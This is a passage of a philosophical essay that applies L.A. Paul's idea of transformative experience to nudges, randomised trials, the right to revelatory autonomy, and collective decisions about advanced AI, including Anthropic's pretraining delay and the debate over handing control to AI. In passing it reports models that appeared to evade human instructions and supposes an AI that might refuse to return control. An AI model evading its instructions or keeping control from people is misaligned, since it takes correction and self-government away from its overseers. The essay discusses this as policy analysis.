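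Pettigrew's test also approves a nudge that he first presents as a reason to reject the original test. A man values life without children at 12 and life as a parent at 8, but if he adopted a child he would value parenthood at 128 and his old life at 4. He would afterwards approve of a nudge to adopt, so the nudge passes the original test, which Pettigrew says seems wrong. In *Nudging for Changing Selves* (2021), a Cardiff University blog post, he adds that even emotional blackmail might pass. But if the man gives three quarters of the weight to his present self, adoption scores 38 and remaining childless scores 12, and Pettigrew concludes that the government may nudge him. His test would reject the nudge only if the man gave his future self less than a thirtieth of the weight. This verdict may be right, because the man stands to gain so much, but it means that a nudge can be legitimate even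 though it replaces the ends of the person it is meant to help.

### What a trial cannot show

A ministry may not be able to settle such questions with a randomised trial. Paul and the sociologist Kieran Healy explain why in *Transformative Treatments* (2018), a paper about experiments in social science. Nobody can observe the same person both with and without a treatment, so researchers divide people into two groups at random, treat one group and compare the averages.

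In Paul and Healy's thought experiment, psychologists recruit students and have a vampire bite half of them. Afterwards all the bitten students report richer lives and don't want to go back, while the others feel as they did before. The bites clearly caused the change, but the data fit two explanations. The bites may have revealed a capacity to enjoy being vampires that the students had always had, or they may have replaced human preferences with vampire ones. Readers know that the second explanation is correct only because they already know what a vampire bite does.

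The same problem arises with an introductory economics course. Researchers have long asked whether studying economics makes people more selfish or whether selfish people choose to study it. If experimenters randomly assigned students to the course and those students became more selfish on average, the result would show that the course caused the change, but not whether it had indoctrinated them or cleared up a confusion that had stopped them from acting on preferences they already had. Measuring each student's selfishness beforehand would make the estimate of the effect more precise, but it wouldn't settle this question. The students' own accounts wouldn't settle it either, since a student might say the course made her more rational in either case.

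In the parental leave example, suppose a trial finds that parents who live under A rate it at 8 and parents in the control group rate it at 6. If A helped parents discover what they already wanted, the 6 was a mistake and the ministry can ignore it. If A gave them new preferences, the 6 was the considered view of the people the policy was meant to help. Pettigrew's formula favours B if the ministry ignores the earlier ratings, and A if it gives them half the weight. So the decision may depend on whether A revealed parents' preferences or changed them, which the trial does not measure. A prospective parent who reads the results has the same difficulty.

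A trial that compared A directly with B would reveal a little more. The two groups would be alike on average at the start, so if both policies merely revealed what parents already wanted, the groups should agree about which is better. In the example they disagree, so at least one policy must have changed its parents' preferences or left them with a mistaken view of the other policy, but the trial would not show which.

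Paul and Healy also argue that a transformative treatment "breaks the inferential structure" of an experiment, because the treated group becomes a new population that no longer matches the control group. This seems too strong if it is about average effects. The control group still shows how the treated people would have answered without the treatment, which is all we need to estimate an average effect. But we can't infer from higher satisfaction that the treatment gave people more of what they wanted before it.

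### Interfering in someone else's choice

If a government cannot tell whether a change would count as an improvement, it might do better to let people decide for themselves. In *Transformative experience and the right to revelatory autonomy*, Akhlaghi (2022) defends a moral right to make such decisions. In one example, Adam is deciding whether to become a parent, and his brother Charlie wonders whether to try to stop him. Charlie might think this permissible if parenthood would be bad for Adam, but he can't know beforehand what it would be like for Adam. Even if he could, he would still have to decide whether the interests of the present or the future Adam matter.

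Akhlaghi argues that Adam has a right to "revelatory autonomy", the right to decide for himself whether to discover who he would become. This right rests on the value of helping to shape who one becomes. Other people may interfere only when something outweighs the right, as when someone wants to find out what a killing spree would be like. The right is stronger when a choice is more likely to change a person's core values, so stopping someone from going to university requires a better reason than stopping them from trying their first cheeseburger.

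Akhlaghi counts rational persuasion as interference, along with force and manipulation. Charlie might wrong Adam by arguing too forcefully, or by talking as if he knew what parenthood would be like for Adam. According to Christ's College, Cambridge, where he worked on the paper, Akhlaghi allows some advice, such as factual information, when the person has asked for it. By this standard, a government campaign urging people to have children would need a strong justification even if everything in it were true.

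Duarte d'Almeida and MacDonald (2025), in *Is There a Right to Revelatory Autonomy?*, reply that such a right cannot hold for many transformative choices and would hold for many choices that are unlikely to transform anyone. They also think Akhlaghi does no better than his rivals at dealing with the fact that people don't know what an experience would be like. One of his examples seems to support this. He says others may stop a man from cutting off the lower half of his body, because protecting a friend from gratuitous harm outweighs the right. But calling the result a harm requires judging how the man's life would go afterwards. Duarte d'Almeida and MacDonald still agree with Akhlaghi that interfering is justified much less often than people suppose, and a government could accept that without recognising a new right.

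Akhlaghi's question is about preventing change, but nudges can also push people into it. Silver (2026), in *Don't Tell Me to Change*, argues that people have a right not to undergo transformative experiences, because they are entitled to affirm the selves they have already made. His example is Samuel, a seventeen-year-old with enough credits to start university a year early. Silver thinks Samuel's parents would wrong him by making him skip his last year of school, even if he would end up happier. Silver uses "compel" as broadly as Akhlaghi uses "interfere", so a nudge to adopt a child might infringe this right too, however well it scored on Pettigrew's test.

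Silver allows that morality may sometimes require people to give up this right. When each person can choose separately, as with adoption, a government can respect both Silver's right and Akhlaghi's by leaving people alone, but it cannot respect both when one policy has to apply to everyone. If some citizens want to discover who they would become in a country with open borders and others want to remain as they are, any border policy will disappoint one group.

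## Decisions about advanced AI and other new technologies

Paul has published no argument about AI policy and has talked about technology only briefly, in interviews. Anyone who wants to treat the development of advanced AI as a collective transformative choice therefore has to build the case from her work on other subjects.

### Paul's remarks on technology

In *Do You Want To Become A Vampire?* (2021), an episode of the Center for Humane Technology's podcast, Paul discussed social media with Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin. In its written summary, the Center compares people who join a social network with the prospective vampire. They have one set of preferences before they join and may crave attention afterwards, and it is unclear which preferences should guide the decision. One of the listed "takeaways" is that technology transforms what people want, collectively as well as individually.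 Another is the question of what informed consent could mean if a product changes the preferences on which its users would base their consent. The summary also mentions two possible solutions from other thinkers: James Carse's idea of choosing whatever lets the game go on, and Daniel Schmachtenberger's of choosing the path that takes more interests into account. The summary doesn't quote Paul, so it is evidence of what the hosts took from the conversation, not of what she argued.

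Paul herself discussed AI in *L.A. Paul*, a 2025 podcast interview with Tim Ferriss. When he asked where philosophy would matter most outside universities, one of her answers was AI, particularly the problem of designing machines that respect human values even if they don't share them. She wondered how people would manage this during scientific and conceptual revolutions "where we don't know what's coming down the pike", and added, "Transformative in my view." She did not say that governments can't decide rationally about AI or that they should stop developing it. AI did not come up when Scott Douglas Jacobsen interviewed her about transformative experience for the Good Men Project.

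Her remark points to a difficulty for AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act in line with human values and intentions. If AI changes human values, engineers have to decide whether to align AI with the values people hold now or the ones they will hold later.

### The argument extended to AI

The following argument is a reconstruction, which Paul has not made herself:

1. Wide use of advanced AI will change what people value.
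2. People cannot grasp this change beforehand.
3. So the value of a future with advanced AI is undefined for them now.
4. So cost-benefit analysis cannot settle whether to proceed.

Part of the reconstructed argument is already in print in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026), which applies Paul's framework to decisions people make with the help of AI. According to the paper, a person or group transformed by a decision may value the result differently from before, and no prediction can remove this uncertainty. A model's ranking of the options could make such a decision look misleadingly like an ordinary gamble. This supports the second and third steps of the reconstruction, but the paper is about consulting AI on a choice, while the reconstruction is about whether to build AI. A government that asked an AI system to forecast the effects of AI would face both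 problems.

"Transformative AI" also has another established meaning. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) uses the term for AI that could change society dramatically, with or without human-level abilities. Such AI might double everyone's income without changing their core values, and a fairly modest chatbot could change people's values with little effect on the economy.

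### How far people can foresee the change

Some experimental evidence supports the first step. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports that short conversations with a chatbot changed how people judged violations of moral norms, and that the change lasted at least two weeks. When people conform to the views of other humans, the effect usually fades within about three days. The chatbots' effect on how much participants wanted to punish the violations was less consistent.

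In *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), talking through a dilemma with a chatbot temporarily shifted people's priorities towards themselves, even though the researchers had instructed the model not to advocate any value or recommend any action.

Neither experiment found a change as large as the one a new parent goes through, and *Deflecting the Value Compass* notes that a person's broader ranking of values usually takes years to change. But the first step is about whole populations over decades, including children who have never known life without AI, and small shifts in one direction could add up over that time. So the first step seems likely to be true, although the two short experiments are not the main reason to think so.

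The same experiments make the second step harder to defend. If researchers can measure how values are changing, people can partly foresee the change. A parliament that learns that chatbots make citizens a little more self-centred can use its present values to judge whether that is acceptable, much as it would with a forecast about obesity.

Paul has a deeper kind of ignorance in mind. She told Jacobsen about a paper in which she and her collaborators used *Flatland*, Edwin Abbott's novella about two-dimensional shapes. One shape visits the third dimension and sees that what it had taken for circles are really spheres. When it returns, it cannot explain this to the others, who reject its account. If AI changes people's concepts that thoroughly, a forecast in today's terms will miss what matters most. But nobody can show in advance that a change will be this thorough, so the second step is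 at best a reasonable suspicion.

Castro (2026), in the Newsweek article *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari's worry that within five to twenty years nobody will understand finance, politics or science any more. In Paul's examples, people who become parents or vampires learn what their new lives are like. People in the future Harari describes would have changed without becoming better informed, which makes it harder to see why we should defer to their judgement.

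### What present values can still judge

Sebo and Paul accept that some cases are "relatively easy" because the change would always be good or always bad. Human extinction is the obvious example, since people can know it would be bad without experiencing it. They can also condemn a loss of control in which AI systems override everything people care about. So the third step is true of only some of the futures AI might bring.

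Suppose the present is worth 50, extinction is worth 0, and a future transformed by AI is worth v. If the chance of extinction is one in ten, going ahead is worth 0.9v, which is more than 50 only if v is above about 55.6. Even a government that knows the risk exactly cannot decide whether to proceed if it doesn't know v. But it can conclude that any free measure that reduces the risk is worth taking for any v above zero.

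Even if it learned v, it would have to ask whose values v was measured by. Paul explained this to Ferriss as a failure of "act-state independence", a basic assumption of rational choice theory. She roughly interprets it to mean that an act does not change the state of the person who performs it. Someone who tries a new ice cream can judge it afterwards by the tastes she had before, but not if the ice cream has changed her tastes. The expected utility formula allows an act to change the probability of each state of the world, but it does not allow for an act that replaces u, the chooser's own valuation.

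In the same interview, Paul said that her advice to choose by whether one wants to discover a new way of living applies only if there is already enough evidence of a very high chance that the result will be at least pretty good. People who work on AI disagree about whether it meets this condition. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the risks are not fixed, and that developers and governments can make them "very small" by choosing well. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) replies for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that this would take many years of slower development and probably an international agreement.

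### Trying the technology first

A society could adopt AI gradually instead of committing to it without knowing what it will be like. Sebo and Paul discuss the individual version of this idea, which John Stuart Mill called "experiments in living". For example, someone unsure about a career in finance can do a summer internship. But the internship may not teach her much about what the career is like without already changing her preferences.

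A school that tries an AI teacher for two weeks will learn about its cost and its mistakes, but not what children taught that way for ten years would come to care about. A ten-year trial could reveal this, but by then the children would have grown up.

Unlike an individual, a society can try a technology on some of its members first. If one district adopts AI teachers, the rest of the country can watch and then decide using the values it already has. But it may have trouble understanding what the district's residents report, just as the inhabitants of *Flatland* can't understand reports of a third dimension. It also won't know whether the trial revealed preferences the residents already had or gave them new ones. And the method works only for technologies that can be confined to the trial group, which excludes a chatbot on everyone's phone.

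Gradual adoption can also lead people to an outcome they would have rejected at the start. Suppose a town has ten public services. At every stage, the residents would like AI to run one more of them, but they would rather change nothing than hand over more than three at once. They will approve each of the ten steps and end up with AI running every service, which they would have refused if offered it all at once. The town could set a limit in advance, but that would put its earlier values above its later experience, when the reason for going slowly was to learn from experience.

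Most people will not make these decisions themselves. Paul told Jacobsen that personal choices are like turns in a garden labyrinth, where the walker picks left or right but the gardener has decided where the hedges go. A person who refuses to use AI can keep her own habits, but they may no longer be normal in a society where employers sort job applications with AI and her friends ask it for advice.

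Some objections from people in this position do not depend on transformation. Castro cites a Reuters/Ipsos survey in which 57 per cent of Americans opposed a data centre in their community and 77 per cent worried that data centres would raise electricity costs. A government can weigh complaints like these in the usual way.

Earlier technologies are an uncertain guide. Printing, cars and the contraceptive pill probably all changed what people wanted, which supports the first step, and few people would now give them up. But the people who approve of these technologies grew up with them, so their approval doesn't show that their great-grandparents would have been wrong to object. AI also differs from cars in ways that may matter, since it gives advice on how to live and can help build its successors. Sebo and Paul similarly argue that an individual's reactions to past changes are a good guide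 only if the new change has no hidden differences.

### Precaution and unpleasant surprises

Grant and Quiggin defend the precautionary principle without relying on undefined values. Under the principle, people should guard against serious harm before anyone has proved that it will occur. This adds something to an expected utility calculation, which weights harms by their probability but includes only the harms people have thought of. If decisions of a certain kind have mostly brought bad surprises, the calculated value of the next one is probably too high, and a rule that steers people away from such decisions may serve them better than the calculation.

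Suppose a new pesticide scores 56 in a cost-benefit analysis and the old one scores 50. If new pesticides have on average turned out 10 points worse than their analyses predicted, and the old one has no such record, it makes sense to keep the old one. This reasoning suits environmental policy, where there are many past cases to learn from. Quiggin's *Complexity, climate change and the precautionary principle* also discusses the principle in relation to climate.

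Advanced AI has a shorter record, but it already includes some incidents. In *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Ortutay (2026) reports for the Associated Press that pressure to slow down has grown because some models appeared to evade human instructions. On Grant and Quiggin's reasoning, such incidents are a reason to expect others that nobody has thought of yet. The rule would favour releasing models in stages, keeping the ability to withdraw them, and not letting hospitals or power grids depend on them too soon.

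The principle would not straightforwardly support a ban, because doing nothing can also lead to bad surprises. Amodei rejects a halt partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. The principle does not settle whether he is right, which is an empirical question.

The principle is also little help when values change, because a surprise is bad only by somebody's standards. If people come to prefer the company of machines to that of their neighbours, they may be delighted, although their grandparents would have been appalled. Someone has to decide whose standards apply before using the principle to classify the change as a bad surprise.

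### What a training delay could teach

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model, the long first stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage announcing the delay. The delay runs from November to January and is meant mainly to protect the model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it, and to improve its alignment. Amodei says no incident prompted it. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) adds that the company is moving more than 100 technical staff from work on more powerful models to alignment and related projects.

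During the delay, Anthropic could learn whether its security is good enough and whether its training methods produce models that behave as intended. People already know that they don't want stolen or disobedient AI, so in the example above this work would lower the chance of disaster. But nobody could learn v this way, because that requires living with the model, which has not been built.

Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, describes a second measure. After training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it for research on making later models more capable. Because the model already exists by then, people who examine it may discover possibilities that no one had listed. They will still learn more about the model than about a society that uses it. To find out how AI changes values, researchers would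 have to follow people who use existing models, and six weeks is only three times as long as the follow-up in the chatbot experiment on moral values.

How long a delay is worthwhile can still depend on v. Suppose a short delay cuts the risk of extinction from 10 to 9 per cent but reduces value by 0.1, because patients wait a little longer for new medicines. The delay is better than going ahead at once if v is above 10, as it is for any future worth pursuing. Suppose instead that several years of slower progress would cut the risk to 2 per cent but reduce value by 5.

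short delay = 0.91v − 0.1

long slowdown = 0.98v − 5

The long slowdown is better only if v is above 70. The more a transformed future is worth, the more it makes sense to wait to reach it safely. A person who has no idea whether v is 60 or 100 can therefore confidently support the short delay but still be unable to choose between it and the long slowdown.

Lifland and Amodei disagree about how long it will take to learn to make superintelligent AI safe. Lifland's group estimates that the pretraining delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because other research continues, though the group thinks this estimate is slightly too low. It expects the 14-day wait to have a larger effect, postponing the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and that of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks if Anthropic kept to it throughout the period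 of rapid progress.

Amodei can defend the delay without putting a value on a transformed society, but his case against stopping altogether requires more. People can use their present values to judge the danger from authoritarian states and many of the benefits he expects, such as cures for diseases. But these benefits will arrive together with AI's other effects on people's lives, and he needs some estimate of v to call the combination desirable.

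### Whether later approval would justify a handover

A few days before that announcement, AI executives had argued in public about whether people should ever hand decisions over to superintelligent AI. Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some Anthropic employees think humanity will do so, and in many cases should. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society. According to Castro, Amodei called it absurd to suggest that he wants people to surrender their free will, and Axios stood by its story.

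According to Mills, supporters of handing over some decisions cite self-driving cars, arguing that once statistics show these cars are safer than human drivers, it makes sense for people to drive much less. This is a good argument about cars because passengers want to arrive alive both before and after they give up driving, so everyone can judge the change by the same standard. It is a poor model for government because a system that governed people would influence what they wanted, including whether they wanted it to govern.

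In reply to critics, Amodei similarly distinguished letting AI complete a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug, from letting it govern society. The distinction is useful, but some tasks also shape values. Mills cites Amodei's 2024 suggestion that AI systems might one day lead research and give orders to the humans working under them. Scientists trained in such a laboratory might well learn from it which questions are worth asking, even though nobody had given the AI any power to govern.

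Suppose a country hands over control to advanced AI, and thirty years later nearly everyone is glad. Their happiness would not by itself show that the country should have done so. Paul told Ferriss that the happiness of many vampires does not mean that everyone should become one. Mills mentions Elon Musk's prediction that superintelligence will make humans "like pet Labradors". A person has no reason to want to be a Labrador just because a well-kept one is contented.

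It might help to ask how people came to approve of government by AI. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with AI models, sets out criteria for whether a model has distorted a user's values. They exclude "genuine moral learning", in which the user reflects on the model's perspective, integrates it thoughtfully and feels that the new view is authentically her own. This seems a reasonable test for one conversation, since the user still has most of her old values to check the new one against. After thirty years of government by AI, people might pass it easily because they had lost all the standards by which they would once have objected. Widespread regret would be more informative than approval, because people would regret the handover despite its influence on their values.

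Their contentment would still matter for how others should treat them. Paul suggested to Jacobsen that the preferences of people with Alzheimer's disease may deserve more weight than we tend to give them, even when those preferences conflict with instructions the people wrote while they were well. A contented population might have a similar claim to keep its way of life, but that would not show that its grandparents were right to choose it.

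Approval of human control is no better as evidence, because people who insist on it have grown up in societies where humans decide things and would probably value it less if they had not. Castro quotes Amodei's view that society should never sacrifice "legitimacy or self-determination" for efficiency or security. This is Amodei's reason for keeping AI under democratic control, and it does not depend on how contented anyone would be. Someone who already cares about self-government can accept it without knowing what life under AI would be like, though it will not persuade anyone who would trade some self-government for a cure.

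The two choices also differ in how easily people can reverse them. A country that keeps control can usually hand it over later, but one that has given it up can take it back only if its people still want to govern and know how, and if the AI lets them. Keeping control is therefore the safer choice while so much is unknown, but if AI would have made better medical decisions, some people will die who would otherwise have lived.
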